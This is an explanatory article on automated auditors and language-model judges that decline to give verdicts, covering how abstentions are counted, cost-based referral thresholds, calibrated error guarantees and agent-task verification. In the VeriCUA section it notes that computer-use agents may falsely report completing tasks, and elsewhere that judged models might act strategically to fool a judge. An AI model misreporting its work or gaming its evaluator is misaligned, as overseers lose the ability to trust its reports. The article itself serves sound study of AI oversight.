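# Automated auditors that decline to answer, and the difference between advisory and blocking decisions

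## What an automated audit can answer, and how a declined answer is counted

An automated auditor is software that checks work it did not produce and reports a verdict or a list of problems. The work can be a change to a computer program, a research report, an answer from a language model, or a doctor's order for a drug. Some auditors apply fixed rules, some ask a language model to judge the work, and many do both. Organisations use them when they have more work than their staff can check.

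Many automated auditors can decline to answer as well as pass or fail an item. Someone then has to decide whether an unjudged item goes through, stops, or goes to a person. Depending on that choice, a process using the same auditor can stop ten sound items or 190.

At a software company, an automated auditor might read each change that programmers submit to a shared program before the change goes in. Each change is an item, and a problem the auditor reports is a finding, or flag. A finding is advisory if the programmer sees it and may go ahead anyway, and blocking if the change stays out until someone fixes the problem or a person with authority overrides the finding. Some of the auditor's checks are deterministic, meaning that they are rules in code that give the same result every time, such as a test of whether the program still compiles. The rest of its work is a model's reading, which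 may vary from one run to the next. An abstention is an explicit refusal to give a verdict, which the auditor records separately from both pass and fail. Coverage is the share of all items on which the auditor gives a verdict. A referral is when the company sends an unjudged or disputed change to a person or a stronger auditor.

### Why an auditor has no verdict

An auditor can end up without a verdict because evidence is missing, because its confidence is low, or because the check itself broke. Suppose a change alters how the company computes sales tax. If the specification never states which rate applies, the auditor can't tell whether the change is right. If the specification is complete but the code is hard to follow, the auditor may find the change probably defective without being sure enough to commit. If the test server is down, nothing has examined the change. The company needs a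 better specification in the first case, an experienced reader in the second, and another run in the third, so a log that records only "no verdict" leaves out the information it needs to choose among them.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that separates missing evidence from low confidence, which are easy to confuse. A language model breaks a claim into conditions, and a separate model scores how strongly the available sentences support or contradict each one. The system refutes the claim if any critical condition is contradicted and supports it if all of them are supported. Otherwise, it labels the claim "not enough information". It then computes a confidence score and withholds the label, even if that label is "not enough information", when the score falls below a threshold. The score is the largest gap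 between support and contradiction on any critical condition. A claim with strong support for one critical condition and no evidence for or against another is therefore labelled "not enough information" with high confidence.

Abdaljalil and colleagues use "abstention" only for the withheld label. But when an auditor's job is to pass or fail a change, both outcomes leave the change unjudged, so the audit should count both as abstentions and record the reason for each. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with a declined one.

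Older software standards have separate results for broken checks. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* defines a format for checking a computer's settings against a security checklist. Besides "pass" and "fail", it has "error" for a check that could not finish, for instance because the tool lacked the privileges to read a setting, and "unknown" for output that the tool could not interpret. The result is "notchecked" if the checking engine never evaluated the rule, and "notapplicable" if the rule does not apply to the machine.

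*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to testing the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. It recommends separately reporting responses that the software cannot parse, and it treats an empty set of checks as a configuration error instead of a score of zero. It also counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper answers when the evidence is degraded or the model lacks the authority to act.

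The reason for an abstention also determines who must act on it. The Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a standard from the industry body OASIS for the output of code-checking tools, has the value "open" for a rule that the tool evaluated without enough information to decide, and "review" for a result that a human must judge. In OASIS's *Change draft for #317* (2019), a mailing-list thread from the drafting of the standard, David Keaton explained that "open" means the user should state more assumptions so that the tool can finish its proof, while "review" means a person should look at the result.

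Medical statisticians warn against assuming that a failed check can simply be repeated. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes a missing result, where nobody recorded anything, from an uninterpretable one, such as a blurred scan, and an intermediate one, which falls between positive and negative. The clinic can usually repeat a blurred scan if the blur is unrelated to the disease, but sometimes the two are related, and then the failure is itself informative. The same could hold for an auditor that times out on very long changes, if those changes also tend to have more defects.

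### Silence, defaults and the power to stop

Silence is ambiguous because many auditors report only problems. An empty report on a change may mean that the auditor read the change and found nothing, skipped the file, or crashed before writing anything. SARIF lets a tool record "pass" for each rule it evaluated, which makes a missing result easy to notice. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a running system without such a marker. The system adds up the weight of evidence for each possible label and emits a label only if the sum reaches 1.0. It has no middle band for undecided cases, so the output omits a label at 0.9 just as it omits a label at zero.

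When a change has no valid verdict, the company applies a default, which is either fail-closed (the change stops) or fail-open (it goes through). This default matters only when a verdict is missing, whereas blocking is the power of an actual finding to stop a change. People often use "fail-closed" and "blocking" interchangeably, but a company can choose each separately. It might let findings block changes but allow every change through when the auditor is down, or it might require a completed audit before any change goes in but let the programmer ignore the findings. One auditor can also issue both advisory and blocking findings. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of an AI code auditor, a change stops only if at least one finding is graded BLOCKER.

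People need a way to override a blocking finding, and NIST's format documents each override carefully. The entry records the old and new results, the reason, the time and the name of the person who authorised the change. In the specification's example, a rule failed because an administrator had protected a registry key more strictly than the checklist expected. A human inspected the key and changed the result to "pass", and the original "fail" stayed on file.

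### A thousand changes

Suppose the company's auditor reads 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective.

| Auditor's answer | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Pass | 20 | 710 | 730 |
| Abstain | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All changes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Among those 800 verdicts, 30 are wrong (ten false alarms and 20 missed defects), which gives a selective risk of 3.75%. Selective risk is the error rate among only those items on which the auditor gave a verdict. Abdaljalil and colleagues write the two quantities as

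$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \cdot g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]},$$

where $g$ is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines, and $\ell$ is the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The abstentions vanish from $R$ because $g$ is zero for them. They survive only in the coverage $\phi$.

Neither number measures how well the company's process works, because that depends on how the process handles the 200. Three other measures describe the process. Precision is the share of flagged or blocked items that are defective, recall is the share of all defective items that the process flags or blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags or blocks.

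| Treatment of the 200 abstentions | Changes stopped | Precision | Recall | Sound changes stopped | Reviews of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They pass | 70 | 60/70 = 85.7% | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| They are blocked | 270 | 80/270 = 29.6% | 80% | 190 | 0 |
| A perfect human reviews them | 90 | 80/90 = 88.9% | 80% | 10 | 200 |

The zero in the middle row makes the fail-closed rule look better than it is. Unless the company is willing to abandon 190 good changes, someone has to review 270 changes to find and release them. Blocking without a reviewer therefore tends to become a delayed referral to one.

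Referral looks best in the table, but it takes ten reviews to find each defect. One in ten of the changes the auditor abstained on is defective, the same rate as in the whole batch, so the reviewer finds no more defects than in 200 changes drawn at random. Rereading the 730 passes would be worse, at more than 36 reviews per defect. The referral figures also depend on the reviewer making no mistakes. If the reviewer caught 15 of the 20 defects and wrongly stopped nine of the 180 sound changes, precision would fall to 79.8% (75/94) and recall to 75%.

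Suppose the company forbids the auditor to abstain, and the auditor, forced to guess on the 200 changes it had declined to judge, flags 40 of them, ten correctly. It now has 110 flags, 70 of them correct, for a precision of 63.6%. Allowing it to abstain therefore raised the precision of its flags from 63.6% to 85.7%. But if the company counts abstentions as blocks, the precision of its blocks is 29.6%, less than half of what guessing achieved. A precision figure for an abstaining auditor is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers only the flagged changes or all the blocked ones.

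Even the gain among the flags comes only if the auditor declines the items it would otherwise have got wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested their system with six language models. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with curated evidence, the version running on GPT-5.2 erred on 60.5% of claims when it had to label them all, and on 50.6% of the rest when it withheld the fifth it was least confident about. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, withholding the same fraction raised the error rate for all six models. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. The paper reports substantial falls in error when more items are withheld, but an organisation that could decline only a fifth of its items would have gained nothing on PubMedQA.

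### From recall to precision

Precision also depends on something outside the auditor: how common defects are. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that are defective, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Out of $N$ items, $N\pi$ are defective and the auditor flags $N\pi r$ of them. The other $N(1-\pi)$ are sound, and it flags $N(1-\pi)f$ of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

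$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For the company's flags, $\pi$ is 0.1, $r$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 10/900, about 1.1%, which gives the 85.7% in the table. If the programmers improve until only one change in a hundred is defective and the auditor stays the same, precision drops to 35.3%. If abstentions also block changes, so that $r$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 190/900, it drops to 3.7%, or about 26 sound changes stopped for each defective one. On a test set in which half the items are defective, the same flags would have a precision of 98.2%. That is why precision on a benchmark full of planted defects is a poor guide to precision in daily use, and why *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports recall only alongside the corresponding false-positive rate.

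Forensic scientists have a measure that avoids the problem. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,811 comparisons of fired cartridge cases by 228 firearm examiners, who could answer that one gun fired both, that different guns did, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Nobody knows how often the guns match in real casework, so the paper also gives a likelihood ratio for each answer. For the company's audit, this ratio is how often defective changes get an answer divided by how often sound changes get it. The ratio for a flag is 0.6 divided by 0.0111, or 54. The odds that a change is defective are 1 to 9 before the audit, and multiplying them by 54 gives odds of 6 to 1 after a flag, which is 85.7% again.

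The same calculation works for an abstention. The auditor declined 20% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones, so the ratio is 1 and an abstention doesn't change the odds. Stahlmann and colleagues reserve the word "indeterminate" for such a result. By the raw counts in the firearms study, by contrast, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 35.9% of comparisons where the guns differed and 6.5% where one gun had fired both, so the answer was fairly strong evidence of different guns. Guyll and colleagues argue that prosecutors should therefore disclose such results to the defence. A company choosing a default for its abstentions would benefit from having people judge a sample first, because the right rule depends on how many of the declined changes are defective.

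### Keeping abstentions in the denominator

Leaving abstentions out of a report is the simplest way to deal with them, but it makes almost any auditor look better. If the company drops its 200 unjudged changes, recall rises from 60% to 75% (60 of the remaining 80 defects), and the share of sound changes that the auditor correctly passed rises from 78.9% to 98.6%. An auditor that flagged five obvious defects and abstained on the other 995 changes would have a selective risk of zero.

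Guyll and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 218 firearm examiners with a false-positive rate of 1%. When comparing samples from different guns, the examiners correctly recognised the difference 65% of the time and called another 34% of the comparisons inconclusive. Ignoring the inconclusive answers would suggest that they recognised different guns 99% of the time. *The Neglected Error* (2024), on examiners' decisions to rule out a match, describes a related loophole, in which calling a comparison inconclusive when the examiner could have ruled out a match can lower the measured false-negative rate. Forensic scientists disagree on whether an inconclusive answer is an error.

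*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) gives the clearest argument for a separate category. Its audit checks whether a record system's software follows the system's own declaration of when two records refer to the same thing. Suppose a system declares that rewording a regulation for clarity leaves it the same regulation, but its software issues a new identifier every time the text changes. The audit returns FAIL, and it must show a pair of records that the declaration treats as the same and the software treats as different. It returns PASS if its preconditions hold and no such pair exists. It returns INDETERMINATE if a precondition fails, a needed label is unavailable or unverified, an outcome that matters cannot be computed, or the disclosed parts of the system do not include whatever controls that outcome. Case reasons that comparing software with an unreliable declaration provides no evidence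 for or against the software.

Case follows the definition with a remark titled "Indeterminate Is Not Conformance". An INDETERMINATE result counts as unexamined. Privacy, security, trade secrets and restricted access often cause it. If a report counted it as PASS, a system that nobody can inspect would appear compliant, and its owner would have a reason to disclose less. Counting it as FAIL would be equally wrong, because FAIL requires a pair of records as evidence and an INDETERMINATE result has no such pair. The company may still stop such a change under its own default, but its records should not list the change as a defect found.

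Researchers who don't discard unjudged items still differ on how to count them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a methods paper from 2021, recommends a table with three rows, positive, indeterminate and negative, against the two true states. The company's first table has this form. For accuracy estimates, the paper advises a pessimistic rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is well. Applied to the 1,000 changes, the rule gives a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 21.1%. No default could produce both figures at once, because a change cannot both go through and be stopped, so the pair is a lower bound on performance and does not describe any process the company could run. Stahlmann and colleagues cite evidence that the rule substantially biases accuracy estimates. They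 also found that studies often simply exclude indeterminate results, as 40% of studies of one kind of heart scan did.

The status a tool reports for a check it could not evaluate can affect the score as much as the choice of scoring rule. NIST's default score is the percentage of counted results that are passes, and it counts "error" and "unknown" but not "notchecked". Suppose a computer passes six of ten equally weighted checks and fails two, and the tool cannot evaluate the other two. If the tool tried those two and hit an error, the computer scores 60. If the tool never supported them and reports "notchecked", the same computer scores 75.

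Coverage can go wrong in the same way. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, corrects its own results table. It had defined coverage as one minus the abstention rate, but three of the values in the column were the rates at which items passed a verification step, and only one came from abstentions. The correction splits the column in two and retracts the comparison drawn from it. *Split the Labor* used an evaluation set that left out every case whose true answer was "no determinable reason", the cases needed to measure the value of declining. The paper therefore has no curve of risk against coverage and makes no numerical claim for its abstention rule.

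## Language-model judges that decline below a confidence threshold

Engineers studied when a machine should decline to answer long before language models existed. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow was designing systems to read printed characters. He gave separate weights to wrong readings, refusals and correct readings to look for the system with the lowest expected cost. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for refusing and relates the error rate to the refusal rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of classifiers that can refuse.

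### When a referral is worth its cost

Chow's reasoning extends to an auditor that can pass an item, block it or refer it to a person. Let $p$ be the probability that the item is defective, given the auditor's findings. Let $a$ be the loss from blocking a sound item, $b$ the loss from passing a defective one, and $r$ the loss from a referral. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected loss is then $pb$ for passing the item, $(1-p)a$ for blocking it, and $r$ for referring it, whatever $p$ is.

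Passing is cheaper than referring when $pb < r$, and blocking is cheaper than referring when $(1-p)a < r$. The rule is therefore

$$\text{pass if } p < \frac{r}{b}, \qquad \text{block if } p > 1 - \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \text{refer in between.}$$

There is a range of $p$ in which the auditor should refer only if $r/b < 1 - r/a$, or equivalently $r/a + r/b < 1$. If $r$ is too large to satisfy this, the auditor should never refer and should instead use a single threshold, passing if $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$ and blocking otherwise.

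Suppose a false block has a loss of 10, a miss 100 and a referral 2. To minimize expected loss, the auditor should pass items whose probability of being a violation is below 0.02, block those above 0.80 and refer the rest. Without referral, it should block items above 0.09 and pass the rest.

| Probability of a defect | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 |
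| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 |

Referral reduces loss the most at the single threshold, where passing and blocking both have a loss of about 9.1. If referral had a loss above 9.1, it would never be the better choice.

At these prices, review is the cheapest way to handle the 200 abstentions among the 1,000 software changes in the previous section. One in ten was defective, so passing them all costs 2,000, blocking them all costs 1,800 and reviewing them all costs 400. Of the 70 flagged changes, 86% were defective, so blocking them is right. But 20 of the 730 changes that the auditor passed were also defective. That is 2.7%, just above the lower threshold, so reviewing all 730 (1,460) would cost less than letting the 20 defects through (2,000), even though it takes more than 36 reviews per defect.

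This result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. With the weaker reviewer from the same example, who misses a quarter of the defects and wrongly stops one sound change in 20, a referral costs $2 + 25p + 0.5(1-p)$, and the range of defect probabilities that justify referral shrinks from 0.02–0.80 to about 0.03–0.22. An item with an even chance of being defective should now be blocked rather than referred, because this reviewer misses too many defects when each miss costs 100.

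Chow's rule also needs an accurate value of $p$. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This problem is worse for language models, whose stated confidence is often far too high.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply a version of the cost rule while a model is still reasoning. They assign a value of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong one, and something in between to handing the problem to a fallback. A small network estimates the chance of success from the model's internal activations, and the system stops the attempt as soon as that estimate drops below the fallback's value. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 normally gets 16%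 right. When the system stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

### Comparing auditors that decline different amounts

Many organisations cannot quantify the harm of a miss, but they can say what error rate they would accept. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study this form of the problem, which they call selective classification, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a trade-off between risk (the selective risk of the previous section) and coverage. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, the user sets a risk level, and the classifier rejects as many items as it must to meet that level with high probability.

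A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the 10% of items the auditor is most confident about, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. If the auditor makes fewer errors when it is more confident, the curve starts low and rises. Each confidence threshold corresponds to one point on the curve.

A single score cannot replace the curve. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. The paper therefore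 compares error rates at the same coverage.

They also split the error rate into parts. If $r_0$ is the error rate when the system answers everything, $c$ is coverage and $G$ is the share of the declined items that it would have got wrong, then for a system that only withholds answers

$$R = \frac{r_0}{c} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G.$$

When forced to guess, the company's auditor made 70 errors in 1,000 changes, 40 of them on the 200 changes it would otherwise have declined. So $r_0$ is 7%, $c$ is 0.8 and $G$ is 20%, which gives the 3.75% error rate found earlier. If it had declined 200 changes at random, both $G$ and the error rate would have been 7%.

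The full formula has another term for models whose answers improve in training. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% of those withheld using a good confidence score applied from outside the model. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that training had improved its answers. An outside threshold is also more practical because a company can adjust it when reviewers become scarce, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

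### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

A language-model judge is a model that reads other models' output and returns a verdict, often on which of two answers people would prefer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a judge that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the verdicts it does give. The strongest model used was GPT-4-turbo, which is long out of date, so the figures for coverage, the share of cases judged, are also out of date. Later systems still follow much of the procedure.

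On AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72.4% of the time. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, was about 22 percentage points, whether the confidence came from the model's output probabilities or from asking the model to state it. Simulating a panel of annotators reduced the error to 9.5 points. This involved prompting the model five times, each time with five example choices from a different human annotator, and averaging the five probabilities. When random choices replaced the annotators' choices, the error still fell to 11.3 points. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore seems to come from asking several times with varied prompts, and little from imitating real people.

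Jung and colleagues then set the threshold using 500 items with known human preferences. They started with a very strict threshold and counted how many items the judge accepted and how many of those it got wrong. From these counts they computed an upper bound on the true error rate, and they kept loosening the threshold as long as the bound stayed under the target. Because the judge is more often wrong when it is less sure, they could stop the first time the bound exceeded the target. Testing the thresholds in this fixed order also meant they didn't have to correct for trying many of them.

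Finally, they arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, evaluates every item first. The items it declines go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and the items GPT-3.5-turbo declines go to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on items that the earlier judges declined. If all three decline, the system abstains.

On ChatArena, which consists of real conversations with chatbots, the target was at most 15% disagreement with people. The cascade judged 63.2% of the items and disagreed with people on 14.2% of those. The guarantee was supposed to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets, and the cascade met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Two simpler methods did worse, which shows why the calibration matters. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's judgments at 85% confidence or higher, without calibrating that confidence, met the target in 0.1% of splits. Choosing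 the loosest threshold whose measured error was under 15% met it in 54.4%, because without a margin for sampling error, the actual error exceeds the target about half the time.

On summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), the target was 10%, and 90.8% of splits succeeded at 55.7% coverage. On Auto-J, a benchmark that allows ties, the target was 20%, and 90.2% of splits succeeded at 42.6% coverage.

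With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item. Using one instead of five brought the cost to about a third less than asking GPT-4-turbo, and reduced coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Jung and colleagues also asked several people to judge the same ChatArena items. On items the cascade accepted, 90.2% of the annotators sided with the majority, compared with 81.5% on items it declined. The judge was therefore declining items that people also find hard. If a company refers such items to one person, the weaker reviewer in the cost example is the realistic one.

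### Two kinds of margin

*Trust or Escalate* uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely. Suppose the judge accepts 100 calibration items and gets five wrong. The measured error rate is 5%, but the bound at 95% confidence is 10.2%, so a company with a 10% target must reject that confidence threshold. With four errors, the bound would be 8.9% and the threshold would pass. The judge therefore needs a measured error rate of 4% or less on 100 accepted items to meet the 10% target, and it usually gets there by declining more items. The margin narrows with more data. With 1,000 accepted items, the judge can make about 84 errors and still meet the target.

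Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a smaller margin. SCOPE also judges which of two answers is better, and it begins by showing the judge each pair in both orders, since language models often favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.1 when A comes second. It has only expressed a liking for first place. SCOPE averages the two numbers to 0.5 and computes the entropy,

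$$s = -\left[\bar p \log \bar p + (1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p)\right],$$

which is highest at exactly 0.5, so this pair gets the maximum uncertainty. If the two numbers had been 0.9 and 0.8, the average would be 0.85 and the uncertainty much lower.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, a family of methods that use labelled examples to control errors without assuming anything about the shape of the data. For a target error $\alpha$, SCOPE picks the loosest threshold at which

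$$\text{errors} - \alpha \times \text{accepted} \le -1$$

on the calibration set. Every correct verdict adds $\alpha$ to a reserve and every wrong one takes out $1-\alpha$, and the reserve must end up at 1 or more. At a 10% target, 100 accepted items may contain nine errors, where Clopper–Pearson allows four.

SCOPE's smaller margin comes with a weaker guarantee. A Clopper–Pearson bound at a fixed threshold limits the error rate for at least, say, 95% of the calibration sets that a company might draw. SCOPE limits only the average error rate over all such sets, so the threshold from the company's own set may be too loose.

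Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, excluding ties. They used half the pairs for calibration and repeated the split 1,000 times. At a 10% target, average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Because these averages are so close to the target, many individual splits probably exceeded it. Coverage varied far more than error. The judge Qwen2.5-32B covered 98.3% of pairs on RewardBench but 50.2% on MT-Bench, where it disagreed with people on 21.7% of pairs when it answered them all. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B covered 24.6% of MT-Bench pairs at the 10% target and only 1.8% at a 5% target.

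### Looking for evidence before declining

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact that it could look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that searches the web before it abstains. The judge first decides from memory whether a model's answer to a question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the judge's uncertainty is now below a second threshold, and abstains otherwise.

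The researchers calibrated the two thresholds together. For every possible pair, they computed a Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts, then chose the pair with the highest coverage among those whose bound met the target. They used 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and HotpotQA) and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

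With Qwen3-8B judging its own answers at a target error rate of 20%, the second attempt raised coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts. The error rate was 18% on both. Answers from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, were harder to judge, and the best judge covered only 53% of HotpotQA.

The retrieved evidence may explain less of this gain than Badshah and colleagues suggest. In one control, the judge reconsidered its verdict without new evidence, and coverage on HotpotQA reached 7%. In another, they used the search prompt but left the space for results empty, and coverage reached 57%. They compare the 74% with "at most 0.07" for the controls without retrieval, which overlooks the second control. In their table, changing the prompt accounts for most of the gain on HotpotQA and more than half of it on TriviaQA, where coverage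 rose from 59% to 83% with the results left empty and to 100% with real results. Search results also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

The proof of the guarantee also assumes that the pair of thresholds was fixed in advance, but the system searches for the best pair on the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration items there can be a million pairs, and some will look good by chance. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of pairs, so one in 20 becomes one in 20 million. The correction had the following effect on coverage at a 20% target:

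| Benchmark | Coverage as reported | Coverage with the corrected guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |

With the correction, at a 10% error target, coverage fell from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. Badshah and colleagues point out that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items. Average error stayed under the target without it, which is decent evidence that the uncorrected thresholds work on these benchmarks. But the formal proof does not cover the uncorrected version, which produced the high coverage figures.

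All three systems have results at a 10% target:

| System and strongest judge shown | Data | Achieved error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, GPT-4-turbo | TL;DR | under 10% in 90.8% of splits | 55.7% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 9.8% | 98.3% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-32B | Chatbot Arena | 9.9% | 55.1% |
| Judge with search, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 9% | 78% |
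| Judge with search, Qwen3-14B | PopQA | 9% | 89% |
| Judge with search, Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 8% | 26% |
| Judge with search, Qwen3-14B | Natural Questions | 5% | 5% |

The rows for the judge with search are for answers by Qwen3-8B and use the uncorrected thresholds. Calibration keeps the achieved error nearly the same everywhere, so harder tasks lower the coverage instead and leave more items for people.

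### What a guaranteed error rate leaves open

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over accepted items. Suppose a judge accepts 900 routine software changes with a 5% error rate and 100 security changes with a 50% error rate. It makes 95 errors in 1,000 verdicts, which meets a 10% target even though its verdicts on security changes are worthless. A company that cares about security changes has to calibrate on them separately, which requires enough labelled examples.

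The average also treats all errors alike. At the costs used earlier, 100 false blocks cost 1,000 and 100 misses cost 10,000, yet either would be a 10% error rate in 1,000 verdicts. Separate error-rate targets for blocks and passes would come closer to the cost rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposed a threshold for each class for much the same reason.

What counts as an error also depends on the calibration labels. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference. When Badshah and colleagues instead required an exact word match, coverage on Natural Questions at a 20% target dropped from 81% to 11% for the judge Qwen3-14B. The judge's verdicts were the same, but many of them counted as errors under the stricter labels.

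A confidence threshold removes only low-confidence verdicts, so it misses confident errors. In one of the paper's examples, the judge wrongly accepted that Steve Carell had voiced a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this well documented. It corrected itself after the search results named Johnny Depp. But the system searches only when the first verdict is uncertain. If the judge's probabilities had matched its confident wording, the system would have accepted the wrong verdict without searching.

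If such errors are common in the calibration data, the guarantee still holds but coverage falls sharply. This is presumably part of why no judge covered more than 2% of HotpotQA at a 5% target. If the errors become common only after calibration, the threshold does not change and the error rate rises.

This second case violates exchangeability, the assumption that new items are similar enough to the calibration items that the two could be shuffled together unnoticed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports that on PopQA, with a 15% error target, Qwen3-14B could accept nearly all its verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers, because 88% of them were correct when it used search. Only 77% of its verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers were correct. A company that switched to the larger model and kept the old thresholds would therefore have had an error rate of about 23%, with no sign of the problem in the judge's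 output. For this reason, the paper says that any change of task, judge or judged model requires a new calibration.

Judges still largely met their error targets under milder changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on another group, and it met its targets in more than 90% of splits. At a 10% target its error was 9.9%, though it covered only 31.8% of the items. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later. Well over half of the top three results had moved or disappeared, but error on HotpotQA at the 20% target was still 18%, and coverage fell only from 74% to 72%. In both tests the new items were about as hard as the old ones. Neither test involved anyone trying to fool the judge, and Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour by the judged models as one thing that could weaken SCOPE's guarantee.

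### Confirming a failure before reporting it

An auditor can also filter its verdicts by looking for independent evidence instead of relying on a confidence score. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether AI agents that operate computers have completed their tasks. An agent may report that it saved a file when it did not, so the verifier lists the task's requirements and inspects screenshots, files and databases to see whether each is met. It counts a requirement as unmet only after finding separate pieces of evidence against it.

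In one experiment, a model first used the last few screenshots to judge recordings of agents at work. The researchers kept a "fail" verdict only if a longer inspection also resulted in one.

| Dataset | First "fail" verdicts | Precision | Confirmed verdicts | Precision | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 431 | 88.4% | 212 | 92.0% | 49.2% |
| OSReward | 625 | 83.8% | 179 | 92.7% | 28.6% |
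| OSReward, hard subset | 185 | 80.0% | 54 | 88.9% | 29.2% |

On OSReward, confirmation removed 88 of the 101 false alarms but also 358 of the 524 correct verdicts. That trade-off may be worthwhile when a finding will block something without further review. VeriCUA also used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per OSReward recording as three simpler judges combined.

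Most of the unconfirmed verdicts were still correct, including 80% of the 446 that Sun and colleagues dropped on OSReward and 85% of those dropped on WebArena. They mostly went unconfirmed because the recording didn't contain enough evidence. A company that treated these items as passes would let through a batch in which at least four out of five are defective. At the earlier prices and with a perfect reviewer, the WebArena items should be blocked, the OSReward items are almost exactly at the threshold of 0.80, and those in the hard subset, at 76%, should go to a person.

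When VeriCUA can inspect the machine itself, it abstains if the evidence does not settle whether the task succeeded. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it decided 82% of cases, and 95.1% of those decisions were right. Sun and colleagues treat each abstention as a verdict that the task failed, a fail-closed default, which makes VeriCUA right in 90.5% of all cases. Letting it read files and databases as well as the screen raised the share of cases it could decide from 45% to 82%, while the number of failed tasks it wrongly accepted stayed at three out of 41. Changing the confidence threshold could not have done that, because the screen alone did not contain the answer.

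## A GPU-code audit that certifies only what it can check

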